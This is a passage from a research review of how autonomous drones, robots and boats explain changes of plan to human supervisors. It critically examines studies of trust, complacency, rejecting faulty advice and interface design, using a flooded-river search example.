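| Situation awareness, out of 100 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 0.46 |

Participants liked the adapted explanations better and felt they understood the robot better, but they did not save significantly more survivors. This is not very surprising, since Kap deliberately kept the amount of information the same in every style. A leader who learned that a survivor was stuck could make the same decision however the robot phrased it. The situation awareness test was also too lenient to be very informative. A participant who placed the robot at (15, 15) when it was at (30, 30) still scored 6 out of 10 for that answer.

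Participants' comments suggest that some paid little attention to the wording. Several found the explanations too long or too frequent, and two had trouble following both the map and the chat box. One trusted the offered choice without reading the explanation.

Kap also counted how often leaders followed the robot's advice, which is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring overrides. Leaders who received adapted explanations followed it 4.7 times on average, and the others 6.2 times (p = 0.038). The leaders with adapted explanations trusted the robot more even though they followed its advice less often, and Kap suggests that they may have understood the advice better.

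The counts can't show whether a clearer explanation helped people turn down bad advice, because Kap did not record how much advice each leader received. The amount probably varied, since the robot explored at random. If the adapted group had received six pieces of advice each and the other group ten, the adapted group would have followed 78% of its advice and the other group 62%, which would reverse the result. The figures may also contain an error, because the adapted group had the lower average but the higher median (6, against 5 for the other group). Even with the totals, a researcher would need to know which pieces of advice were wrong.

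## Experiments on whether explanations lead to correct decisions

Kap's count of accepted advice could not show whether the advice people followed was good or bad. To find out, researchers need a machine that is sometimes wrong and separate counts of the good choices people accept and the bad choices they reject.

In most experiments of this kind, the machine gives advice or raises an alarm, and the person responds before anything moves. The B drone, however, is already flying towards the bend, so the operator accepts its choice by doing nothing.

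### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, and used an automated aid to help them decide whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier.

Students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted the aid more and relied on it more, which reduced disuse of good aids but also increased reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted".

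This makes sense, because a general reason for errors applies equally to every slide. Suppose the river operator has watched the B drone chase two buoys, and then learns that its vision model confuses round floating objects with heads. She may forgive the drone because the mistake now seems understandable. But the same explanation could apply to a drone that is wrong once in twenty sightings or one that is wrong half the time. She needs the drone's error rate to know how far to trust it, and a picture to know whether it is wrong this time. The general reason becomes useful if she has the picture, because she will know what kind of mistake to look for.

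### Accepting sound choices

In the main experiment in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, 27 people each played a commander outside a damaged building, while a simulated robot inside proposed routes. Each person worked through 12 maps, knowing that the robot's map might differ from theirs. They judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable, but they could also pass or ask for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to their map.

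A right answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Asking for an explanation cost 5 points, and passing was free. A participant with a chance *p* of answering correctly could therefore expect

50*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 20

points without an explanation. Asking was worthwhile if it raised *p* by more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points.

The researchers also warned participants that they would lose 400 points for approving a route the robot couldn't follow, although every route was in fact workable. With this penalty, participants who saw more than a one-in-nine chance that a route was unworkable should pass, even if they were sure it would be the best route if it worked. The threat probably helps explain why participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot took the best route on their own map. Participants also varied considerably, and one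 cluster was much more willing to ask than the rest. The request rates need some caution because the paper bases them on 447 plans (382 that needed explaining and 65 that didn't), but 27 people judging 12 maps each could have made only 324 judgements.

Participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the answer that the researchers counted as correct. Some explanations listed every difference between the two maps, and others gave only the smallest set of corrections that made the robot's route look best. A third kind covered only the actions in the robot's plan. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), this kind proved that the route would work but not that it was the best.

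In those cases the researchers accepted "merely workable" as the right answer, even though the robot's route was the best on its map, so their score measures whether people drew the conclusion the explanation supported. Encouragingly, people did not read more into an incomplete explanation than it contained. But the robot's map was always accurate, so nobody had to reject a false correction. The scores also cover only people who asked for an explanation, so they don't measure how much the explanations improved on unaided judgement.

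The same paper reports a study in which 22 people played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's map. Most agreed that the corrections were necessary but were less confident that they were sufficient. Some added a comparison of how long different routes would take. A commander deciding whether to override the robot would probably want that comparison, because a list of blocked passages does not show how much time she would lose by insisting on another route.

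### Rejecting faulty choices

Much of the research on rejecting bad advice uses the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. An "agent" here is a robot or software that can act or advise on its own. The model uses the three levels of situation awareness to specify what information an agent should display. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews the model for the Australian defence department.

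| Level | What the agent displays | Flooded-river example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current action and goal | "Leaving Sector B to circle outer bank" |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "Possible person in branches, image attached" |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, and how uncertain it is | "Half of Sector B will stay unsearched; person 60% likely" |

Intent belongs mainly to level 1 and consequences to level 3. Experimenters usually start with the least information and add more to see when people's decisions improve.

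In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues gave participants command of several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended two plans, a first choice and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of the eight, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants performed better as the agent displayed more information.

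An overall score can improve in more than one way, however. The agent gives sound recommendations in five of the eight missions and faulty ones in three, so someone who always accepts them gets five missions right. Someone who accepts four sound recommendations and rejects one faulty one also gets five right. That person could reach six by accepting the last sound recommendation, which requires only more compliance, or by rejecting another faulty one, which requires finding an error.

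Participants in this experiment had a reasonable chance of finding errors because the evidence against the agent came from outside it. The river operator would be in the same position if a police officer had just radioed that the missing man was safe on a bridge. If the drone says it is leaving Sector B because of a shape in the branches, she can tell that it doesn't know about the call. In many plan deviations, however, the robot knows more than the person does, and the person has no outside evidence to check its reason against.

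*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar task in which participants defended a base with a team of different vehicles. The study looked at performance, response time, workload and trust calibration (whether people's trust matches how reliable the agent is). Trust calibration is the most relevant to overrides, since an operator who trusts every agent equally will override a good one too often or a poor one too rarely.

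Bhaskara compared five studies of transparency, including Mercado and colleagues' experiment and earlier work by Stowers. Operators generally performed better when they could see the agent's reasoning, but some did worse when they received still more information. Messages about uncertainty had especially mixed effects, raising usability ratings in Mercado's experiment but lowering them in Stowers's. In the one study that measured situation awareness, seeing the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes improved it, but the benefit disappeared when the agent also displayed uncertainty. Chen co-wrote several of these studies, so they are not entirely independent tests of the model.

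A convoy experiment comes closer to the case of a robot changing its plan. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had participants supervise three vehicles on a simulated route. When a possible hazard appeared ahead, an agent called RoboLeader could suggest an alternative route. Some suggestions were wrong. The researchers counted how often participants accepted these and treated such acceptances as complacency, meaning that people relied on the agent without checking it.

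In one experiment, participants had information only about hazards on their current route. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. But when the agent added information that made the situation ambiguous, they became more complacent, performed worse, and trusted the agent in a way that matched its reliability less well. People who cannot tell what an extra detail means may stop weighing the evidence and defer to the agent.

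In the other experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and individual differences mattered more. This fits Horvitz and Barry's view that information has no value if it doesn't change the decision, since people who could compare both routes needed the agent's reasons less. Wright and colleagues suggest that more information about the surroundings can also offset some of the harm from a confusing explanation.

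### Agreeing with a system that detects attacks on drones

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed figures on how much people rely on a system that is sometimes wrong. The system looks for cyberattacks on drone networks, such as fake signals or floods of traffic. The 57 participants, all with some experience of AI or machine learning, examined 20 of its alerts after the event. The system was right about 14 and wrong about 6. The study didn't involve drones changing their plans, and participants didn't have to act before something went wrong.

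One group saw only the system's verdict. Another had a dashboard that showed which measurements had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The third could ask questions of a chatbot that used the same explanation methods. The researchers recorded participants' decisions before and after they used the interface.

| Average, from 0 to 1 | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
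| Agreement with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switching to the system's verdict after disagreeing | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Adopting a correct verdict after starting wrong | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Keeping a correct answer when the system was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of the final decision | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The fourth measure, appropriate self-reliance, fell from 0.57 to 0.11, which means that people who had spotted a mistake usually gave up their objection after talking to the chatbot. Accuracy still rose, because the system was right more often than not and people accepted more of its correct verdicts.

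Although accuracy increased, participants could have scored 0.70 by accepting all 20 verdicts without reading them. The chatbot group scored 0.71 and the dashboard group 0.74. With 19 people in each group, neither score is clearly better than 0.70.

If each final answer either accepted or rejected the verdict, average agreement (*A*) and average accuracy (*C*) determine how many correct and incorrect verdicts people accepted. The number of incorrect verdicts accepted is then 10(*A* − *C*) + 3, and the number of correct ones is 10(*A* + *C*) − 3. The last column of the table uses the river payoffs of 10 for accepting a sound choice, −30 for accepting a faulty one and 0 for rejecting.

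| How people decided | Correct verdicts accepted, of 14 | Wrong verdicts accepted, of 6 | Average value per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the verdict only | 10.6 | 4.2 | −1.0 |
| With the dashboard | 13.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| With the chatbot | 13.0 | 4.8 | −0.7 |
| Accepting everything | 14 | 6 | −2.0 |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this calculation, both interfaces helped people accept correct verdicts, but neither helped them reject wrong ones, and the chatbot made them slightly worse at it. With the river payoffs, an operator using the chatbot would do worse than one who rejected everything, while an operator using the dashboard would roughly break even.

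The dashboard group accepted no more wrong verdicts than the group without explanations, even though its self-reliance was much lower. Self-reliance covers only people who disagreed with a wrong verdict from the start, so it leaves out anyone who first agreed with the system and then found the mistake by looking at the evidence. The dashboard may have led some people to drop correct objections while helping others notice errors they had missed.

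Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made its verdicts easier to accept without checking. That is plausible, but they report no test that directly compares self-reliance with the chatbot and with the dashboard. Their p-values for agreement and self-reliance, both below 0.001, may overstate the certainty, because 19 people per group with this much variation would normally produce much smaller test statistics than those reported.

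The researchers also included confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers, so people could not rely on the system's confidence and had to examine the explanations. The results may therefore underestimate how well people could do with a system that is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, because its confidence would give them another clue.

### Declining a ship's manoeuvre

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive explanations on a decision much like the river operator's. Four experienced marine officers watched videos of a simulated eight-metre boat whose software proposed leaving the boat's route to avoid other vessels. They could accept the manoeuvre or decline it and take over.

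The software gives each possible manoeuvre penalties for factors such as collision risk, breaches of the traffic rules and departures from the planned course or speed. It proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total penalty. To explain the choice, it compares the proposal with staying on the original route and with one other option, such as slowing down. In each comparison, it picks the penalty on which the proposal has the biggest advantage and expresses it in terms a sailor would recognise, such as how close the vessels will come to each other.

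Here is an invented comparison between turning to starboard and slowing down:

| Cost | Turn to starboard (proposed) | Slow down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| Breach of traffic rules | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Departure from planned course | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| Departure from planned speed | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Total | 8 | 16 | −8 |

The explanation would be that the turn keeps the boat farther from the other vessel. It would leave out the large departure from the planned course, because the method uses only costs on which the proposal does better. But the supervisor may care about that departure, for instance if she knows of fishing nets on that side.

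The method can also always find a reason for its proposal, because a manoeuvre with a lower total cost than another must be lower on at least one of the separate costs. This is true even if the software has the other vessel's position wrong. A supervisor therefore learns very little from being given a reason, and needs to check whether it is true. In this study the software had the other vessels' exact positions, so the officers never faced such an error.

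All four officers accepted the proposals in the two encounters with a single vessel. In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three declined because they wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules. The fourth accepted and said that comparing the alternatives had helped. In the last encounter, also with two vessels, one officer declined.

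These refusals show that an explanation does not make experienced people accept whatever the software proposes. But there was no agreed right answer, so it is unclear whether the three officers avoided a mistake or rejected a good manoeuvre, and there was no group without explanations for comparison. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet established whether contrastive explanations help supervisors decide whether to accept or reject a proposal. The officers liked having the comparisons but were unsure whether the information was enough for the decision.

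Three of the four would have preferred to choose the alternative themselves. That would take longer, but it could make errors easier to find, since a supervisor who suspects that the software missed a better option could ask about that option directly.

### Deciding in time

In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, explanations gave people more text to read but did not slow them down or increase their workload. Bhaskara found much the same across the transparency studies.

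However, an average response time can hide that explanations speed up some decisions and slow down others. Suppose an operator without explanations takes 12 seconds over each of eight recommendations, five sound and three faulty. With explanations, she accepts the sound ones in 9 seconds but takes 17 seconds to reject the faulty ones. Her average is still 12 seconds, but if she rejects the B drone's move five seconds later, the drone has gone another 50 metres the wrong way. Wright and colleagues recorded decision times separately for correct rejections and mistaken acceptances, which is a better way to look for this problem.

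Other studies provide less evidence about speed. In the study by Jose and colleagues, for example, the officers could pause and rewind the video. Their ratings suggested that the explanations added to their workload, although one officer thought the explanations could shorten reaction times in encounters with several ships. In a simple encounter, another officer ignored the explanation because the boat's path already made the reason obvious.

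The boat's software simulates the next stretch of the voyage in five-second steps and gives an explanation when it first predicts that the boat will leave its planned course or speed, so the supervisor has time to read it before she has to decide. A drone could do the same when its battery is running low, since it can predict several minutes ahead that it won't finish its sector, but it can't give much warning of a man it has only just seen.

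An early explanation can also go out of date. The other vessels in this study always held a straight course, but if a real vessel turned after the supervisor had approved the manoeuvre, the supervisor might need a new explanation and have less time to read it.

### Giving the person something to check

As in the river example, an explanation helps someone find an error only if it shows her something she can check. An accurate account of the system's reasoning may not be enough.

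Researchers can show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the system reached its verdict. Nguyen and colleagues did this by replacing the measurements that their explanations ranked as most important with values from other records. If the system's confidence in its verdict dropped sharply, those measurements had influenced the verdict. An explanation of a wrong verdict can pass this test as easily as an explanation of a right one. A faithful account of why the B drone mistook a buoy for a man might correctly cite the buoy's round shape and its position near the branches.

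The kind of reason therefore matters a good deal. The examples below are invented.

| Reason the drone gives | What the operator can compare it with | Mistake she could catch |
|---|---|---|
| "Person detected, 90% confidence" | Nothing, unless she knows how often such claims are right | Probably none |
| "Person detected", with a close-up photograph | Her own knowledge of what people and debris look like | A buoy or a log |
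| "Warm object on bank, thermal camera only" | Reports of animals or machinery nearby | A cow or a running generator |
| "Detouring round closed bridge, map from 06:00" | A later radio report that the bridge is open | An out-of-date map |

A reason can help even without a picture if it includes the source of the robot's belief. Bhaskara describes an example from Lyons, who developed another transparency model, in which a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensor readings. An operator who knows this and learns that the ground sensors are no longer reliable has reason to doubt the robot's conclusion and take manual control.

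The person also needs to know enough to make the check. A firefighter can recognise a buoy at once, but someone who knows which measurements triggered an intrusion alert still needs to know what those measurements normally look like.

Even with good evidence on the screen, people may accept the system's conclusion without looking at the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues propose requiring people to check it before they can proceed. For example, when the system's confidence is low, they might have to match its claim to a particular trend in the data. The experiment did not include such checks, which are known as cognitive forcing functions. On the river, the drone could prompt the operator to mark the man in the photograph before it continues to the bend.

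This would take several seconds, and the designer would have to decide what happens if she doesn't respond. With the original river payoffs, the drone should go back to Sector B, but if finding the man is worth 90 points, it should carry on.

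## Interface designs for search, rescue and reconnaissance

An operator who is asked to mark the man in a photograph must first notice the photograph. DroneResponse lets each drone decide for itself when to start tracking a person. Four drones can share one screen, and two of them may change their behaviour at the same moment. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang added explanations to this screen and examined how much detail people could take in.

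### Short and detailed explanations on one screen

The left of the screen shows a map, with each drone in its own colour. A panel on the right shows the drones' status and video. When a drone changes its behaviour, a small pop-up automatically appears beside its icon. In the first version, the pop-up named only the event, such as mist. A larger box in the drone's colour gave the drone's action, the reason for it, and operational details such as the new speed and altitude. The box also let the operator acknowledge the change, suspend the autonomous behaviour or adjust its settings.

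Twenty-six students on a drone software course reviewed recordings of this version. When several things happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then made four changes:

- The pop-up pairs the event with the drone's response, such as mist with flying lower and slower.
- The box includes the video frames behind the drone's decision, so the operator can check them without looking elsewhere.
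- The box appears only when the drone's confidence is below a threshold. Otherwise, the border of the drone's status panel changes colour.
- If a drone needs a human pilot, its status says so and a picture of a handheld controller blinks.

Seventy-eight crowd workers each watched one of five recordings of the new version, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. Each recording was about 90 seconds long and froze after a drone had explained itself, and the viewers described what was going on.

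| What happened in the recording | Who followed it |
|---|---|
| A drone mistook an object for a person and tracked it | 87.5% of workers noticed what the drone was doing |
| A drone correctly reported mist | All viewers knew what it was doing and why |
| One drone found a person and another wrongly reported mist, with short explanations | 64% of workers followed both |
| The same two events, with detailed explanations | 48% of workers followed both |
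| One drone changed its path and another needed a human pilot | 70% of workers followed both |

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations should be short when several drones act at once. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If the workers were spread evenly over the recordings, about 16 saw each one, and the gap between 64% and 48% is two or three people. Workers also rated their workload almost the same with short explanations (a median of 86) as with detailed ones (84.5).

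With detailed explanations, 87% of workers knew about the mist, but only 25% recognised that the other drone had switched from searching to tracking. One experienced viewer thought the weather didn't need an alert at all. For a rescue team, it would make sense to hold back the mist alert until someone has looked at the possible victim.

Workers also checked less thoroughly when two drones acted together. More than 80% looked at the video, or wanted to, when there was one event to check, but only about 20% reported looking at both relevant videos when there were two. Workers complained most often about the speed of events, and second most often that objects in the video were hard to recognise. Ten of the fifteen comments about recognising objects came from the recording with the false person.

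Workers answered 23% of the questions about the mission correctly when the drone had mistaken an object for a person, compared with 62.5% when the mist was real. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang take this as evidence that explanations made people more inclined to believe the drones. But nobody watched the missions without explanations, so the study can't establish whether the explanations caused people to believe the mistaken drone.

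The confidence threshold is a weak point in the design because it removes the box, and the video frames in it, whenever the drone's confidence is high. In the list of recordings, the false sighting of a person appears to count as one of these high-confidence cases. The river operator needs a picture when the drone confidently identifies a buoy as a man. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend giving priority to actions that could jeopardise the mission, which would bring the picture back whenever a drone leaves part of its sector unsearched.

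The study's other guidelines are to leave out operational details, prefer icons and animation to text, and limit an explanation to four pieces of information. The limit is based on viewers correctly reporting four details on average. It is a rough guide, since remembering a detail after the screen freezes is different from using it in a decision. The study didn't compare icons with text, so the preference for icons rests on earlier work about visual communication.

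The display for the US Army's Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot, uses icons to show what the robot is doing, why, and what outcome it projects. These correspond to the three levels of the transparency model. On the river, the icons might be an arrow towards the bank, a human figure and a half-shaded sector. A busy operator could read these at a glance, but the icons alone would not give her any details she could check.

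### Comparing the new route with the old one

A person walking through the search area has less room for text and no desk for a screen. *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, by Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, uses a HoloLens 2, a headset that draws images over the wearer's view of the room. Participants searched a grid of virtual boxes for hidden mines while a simulated drone scanned the boxes and guided them. They could reject the drone's advice by walking somewhere else.

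The researchers compared three forms of guidance: an arrow on the floor leading to a pin at the recommended box, a heatmap that coloured each square according to how promising it was, and a combination of the two. Participants found the combined version more trustworthy and easier to interpret. They also departed from the recommended path more often with it than with the arrow alone, which some followed without question and others largely ignored.

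Participants disliked it when the arrow suddenly pointed somewhere else. They found these changes confusing and thought the drone seemed unsure of itself. Some of this was unavoidable, because the drone's sensor raised a false alarm for 10% of empty boxes and missed 1% of mines. Suppose one box in ten contains a mine. After one positive reading, the chance that a box is mined is

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.52.

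If the drone scans the box again and gets a negative reading, the chance falls to about 0.01, assuming the two errors are independent. The arrow could therefore swing towards a box and away again within two scans, even though nothing is broken.

As one remedy, Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes propose penalising new paths that differ a lot from the last one, so that the drone changes its advice only when the gain is worth it. They also propose an alert for the changes that remain. A pin marks the place where something has changed, a voice describes the change and the drone's confidence, and the display alternates between the old and new values. The voice should help with a second complaint, that people missed changes outside their field of view. The alert was a prototype, and the paper reports no test of it.

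*Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, by Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, addresses sudden changes of plan in an online treasure hunt. A player moves through a maze one square at a time and digs for treasure, while drones with unreliable treasure detectors fly ahead and keep recommending where to dig next. A green line ending in an orange cross shows the recommendation. If the recommendation changes enough to need justifying, the old route stays on the screen in grey beside the new one. The US Army Research Laboratory helped fund both papers.

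To decide when a change needs justifying, the software assumes that the player still expects to follow the last recommendation. It then measures two differences between the old route and the new one. *D* is the difference in expected reward. *T* is the difference in path, which counts every square that lies on one route but not the other and gives more weight to squares near the player. The value of a justification is the largest of

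α*D*, β*T* and γ*D* + κ*T*,

where the Greek letters are weights that the designer sets. The drones justify the change if this value exceeds the cost of interrupting the player.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose both routes have the same expected reward, the weights on *T* are 1, and the penalty for an interruption is 2. Each square counts for a fifth less with every step of distance, so a square one step away counts for 0.8 and a square two steps away for 0.64. If the routes differ in three squares each, at distances of one, two and three steps, *T* is about 3.9 and the drones explain. If those squares are instead eight, nine and ten steps away, *T* is about 0.8 and the drones stay silent for now.

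Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of three games and rated from 1 to 5 how useful a justification would be at various moments.

| When the drones justified their advice | Number in 21 turns | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.3 |
| Every fourth turn | 5 | 2.7 |
| When the value exceeded the cost | 5 | 4.2 |

The useful comparison is between the last two rows, which have the same number of messages and differ only in timing. But the ratings came from robotics students judging somebody else's game, so they don't show that better timing leads to better choices.

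The rule would need to change for the river, where the drone alters its own route instead of advising the operator on hers. Distance from the operator matters little there, so the rule could sensibly use the amount of ground the drone is about to leave unsearched instead.

### Results or probabilities

Luebbers and colleagues also compared justifications with different content. A policy justification (in robotics, a policy is a rule for choosing actions) compares the results of following each route. It might give the total number of treasures the player can expect, or the number of moves it will take to find the next one. An environment justification shows the chance of finding treasure at the old and new destinations, either at those two places alone or on a heatmap of the whole maze. The display switches between the old and new figures every 1.5 seconds.

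The researchers analysed the games of 91 people recruited online. Each person played two rounds of 60 turns with one kind of justification or none. The table combines the two versions of each kind of justification.

| Average | Results of each route | Treasure probabilities | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the drones' advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| The same, on turns when the advice changed enough to justify | 56% | 45% | 49% |
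| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move on those turns | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Players who saw the results of each route followed more advice, found more treasure and decided faster than those who saw probabilities. But they trusted the drones less and found the justifications harder to interpret. This is a good reason not to judge an explanation by a trust questionnaire alone.

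The second row matters most for plan deviations, and it is less encouraging. When the advice changed sharply, players followed it only about half the time, with or without a justification. Those who saw results followed it significantly more often than those who saw probabilities, but neither group differed significantly from players who got no justification. Much of the overall gain therefore came on ordinary turns, when there was nothing to justify. Perhaps reading a few comparisons made players more willing to follow the drones in general.

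That would have helped them in this game because the drones gave good advice, and the more of it people followed, the more treasure they found. Luebbers and colleagues acknowledge that players would probably have done worse with incompetent drones, since a comparison of results leaves little room to question the figures. They define a justification as an explanation meant to convince or influence. The comparison succeeded by that definition, but it wouldn't have helped anyone notice if the drones were wrong.

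They recommend comparing results when the robot is more competent than the person or time is short, and showing probabilities when the person knows more. Their design for an augmented-reality headset switches between the two according to the drone's confidence in each area. Where the drone is confident, the wearer sees a coloured arrow to the new target, a grey one to the old target, and a line of text comparing the expected gain from each route. Where it is less confident, she sees a purple-to-yellow heatmap, with pins giving the chance of success at both targets. The paper presents this version as a concept and does not test it on users.

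It has the same weakness as the confidence threshold in DroneResponse, because a drone that is confident and wrong gives the person the version that is harder to question. On the river, the heatmap would only partly fix this. It could show the operator a 60% chance that the missing man is on the outer bank and a 10% chance that he is elsewhere in Sector B, which would let her see how the drone weighed its options. But both numbers come from the drone, so she still needs the photograph to check them.

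### Written updates from boats

An underwater vehicle may have too little bandwidth to send photographs, so its operator has to rely on short written updates. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, by Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, describes software that writes these updates for vehicles on and under the water. The software can explain why the vehicle did something, why it needs to replan, and what it would do if conditions were different. To explain a change of plan, for instance, it might report that the boat has changed course to avoid an obstacle.

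The software sits outside the vehicle's own control system. It tracks five facts about the mission, such as the current objective and whether the vehicle has found an obstacle. It uses a simple decision tree, trained on ten simulated missions, to predict from these facts which of six behaviours the vehicle is carrying out. It then identifies the facts that most influenced the prediction and puts them into a sentence. An operator who disagrees with what the vehicle is doing would still have to override it through its normal controls.

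With this arrangement, a manufacturer that changes the vehicle's control software can retrain the explainer instead of rebuilding it. But the explanation comes from an imitation of the vehicle's decisions, so it can be wrong when the vehicle is right. In simulation, the tree identified the behaviour correctly about 90% of the time. In one example, the explainer gave a false explanation because one of the five facts didn't reflect that the survey had already begun.

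In a trial with two uncrewed boats on the Charles River in Boston, accuracy in identifying what the boat was doing rose to 99%, although the trial left out one of the six behaviours. One boat carried out the mission while the other looked for obstacles. An operator can often see what a boat is doing on the map, and the score does not measure whether the stated reason was the real one. The researchers tried two ways of finding the reason. In the example with the false explanation, the decision tree had used three facts, while the other method attributed the prediction to only one of them. An operator who receives a one-sentence explanation cannot tell that another method would have produced a different one.

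Gavriilidis and colleagues did only an informal evaluation, so it is unknown how operators would react to these updates. If an update gives a false reason that makes a sound change of course look foolish, the operator could override the robot, which the update is meant to prevent.

Spoken accounts can also describe a robot's actions without explaining them. *Why did the Robot do That?* (2017), a poster from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, gives two such accounts of the same trip through a building. One lists the rooms, corridors and elevator the robot used. The other reports that it travelled 26 metres and took 152 seconds on the seventh floor. A supervisor could learn from either account that the robot had arrived, but not why it had taken the bridge instead of another route. The poster also includes pictures that come closer to giving a reason, such as an overlay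 of what the robot's neural network recognises and a path that reflects the robot's preference for certain terrain.

The same poster describes a touchscreen for controlling uncrewed boats that adds the boat's earlier positions, points of interest and navigational information to the mission display. According to the poster, users reported more trust and more confidence in completing the mission, but it gives no data or number of participants. The record of earlier positions is also useful for the search itself. If the B drone's track stays on the map, the operator can see which half of Sector B it has missed without reading any text.

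### Fifteen drones on a sandtable

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) goes much further in this direction. It is designed for one person supervising drones that inspect buildings. The operator wears a headset and sees a floating three-dimensional miniature of the site, called a sandtable after the models that officers use to plan operations. Miniature drones move around the model buildings. Coloured lines show the drones' planned paths, markers show which points they have inspected, and a growing cloud of dots shows what they have scanned. A flat map and a text board with the status of every drone float beside the sandtable.

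To intervene, the operator selects a drone on any of the three displays. A panel opens with the drone's camera view and buttons to send it home or take manual control. She can also reroute the drone by placing new waypoints on the sandtable. After flying to them, it goes back to inspecting the nearest surface on its own. Meanwhile, the other drones continue without her.

This display shows where each drone is and where it is heading, and the status board can show that a drone has stopped because it has lost GPS or come too close to something. But none of the displays that Xu and colleagues list gives a reason when a drone changes its route on its own, for example to resolve a conflict with another drone. The operator sees a new line on the sandtable and has to work out why the route changed.

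Six experienced pilots tried the interface with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilots questions about it.

| Average | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status, from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Knowing why drones had stopped, from 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
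| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

With only six pilots, small differences mean little, but the fall between 5 and 10 drones is large. Pilots with ten or more drones still had a fair idea of how the inspection was going, but they often didn't know why a particular drone had stopped, even though the status board showed the cause. They also stopped trying to improve the drones' routes and dealt mainly with alerts. An operator in that position would struggle to notice an unexplained detour, let alone judge it.

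One pilot said that knowing in advance where the drones were going would help him know where to direct his attention. When a pilot intervened, an early version of the interface automatically centred, rotated and enlarged the sandtable around the selected drone and then followed it. This was fast, but pilots said it made them lose track of the wider mission, so the researchers replaced it with a gentler zoom.

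Firefighters who had helped design DroneResponse, by contrast, said that once a drone had detected a victim, they wanted to give that victim all their attention. Each preference suits its setting, since a building inspection has no victim to rescue. A display could satisfy both by making the view of the victim easy to enlarge but leaving the operator to do so. Xu and colleagues say that FleetScape's performance in search and rescue has yet to be investigated.

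### A message for the B drone

The B drone is fourteen minutes into its flight and has just turned towards the bend. A pop-up in the drone's colour appears beside its icon on the map, with a close-up photograph and one line of text:

> **Going to circle outer bank: possible person. Half of Sector B unsearched.**

Two buttons, "Continue" and "Return to Sector B", appear below it. Together, the message and photograph give the drone's next action, the reason for it, something to check, and the work the change leaves undone. The rest of the map does not change.

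If the operator taps the photograph, it enlarges beside the live video, and three more lines appear:

> The evidence comes only from the daylight camera, and two earlier sightings today were both buoys. **If B continues**, a drone can start on the rest of Sector B in 4 minutes. **If B returns now**, most of Sector B will be searched on this battery, but the outer bank will not be checked.

The details are invented, but each part has a finding behind it.

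| Part of the message | Finding |
|---|---|
| Pop-up beside the drone's icon | Viewers lost track when they had to match drones on the map with the panel (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang) |
| "Going to circle outer bank" | Listeners could usually identify a robot's goal after hearing a few well-chosen steps (Persiani and Hellström) |
| Close-up photograph, however confident the drone is | Most of the experienced viewers accepted a false sighting, and workers found objects in the video hard to recognise (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang) |
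| "Half of Sector B unsearched" | People judging a robot's route added comparisons of how long each route would take (*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*) |
| Further detail only on request | Fewer workers followed two events when the explanations were detailed (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang) |
| Earlier sightings and their outcome | A general reason for errors made people rely on an aid even when they shouldn't (Dzindolet and colleagues) |
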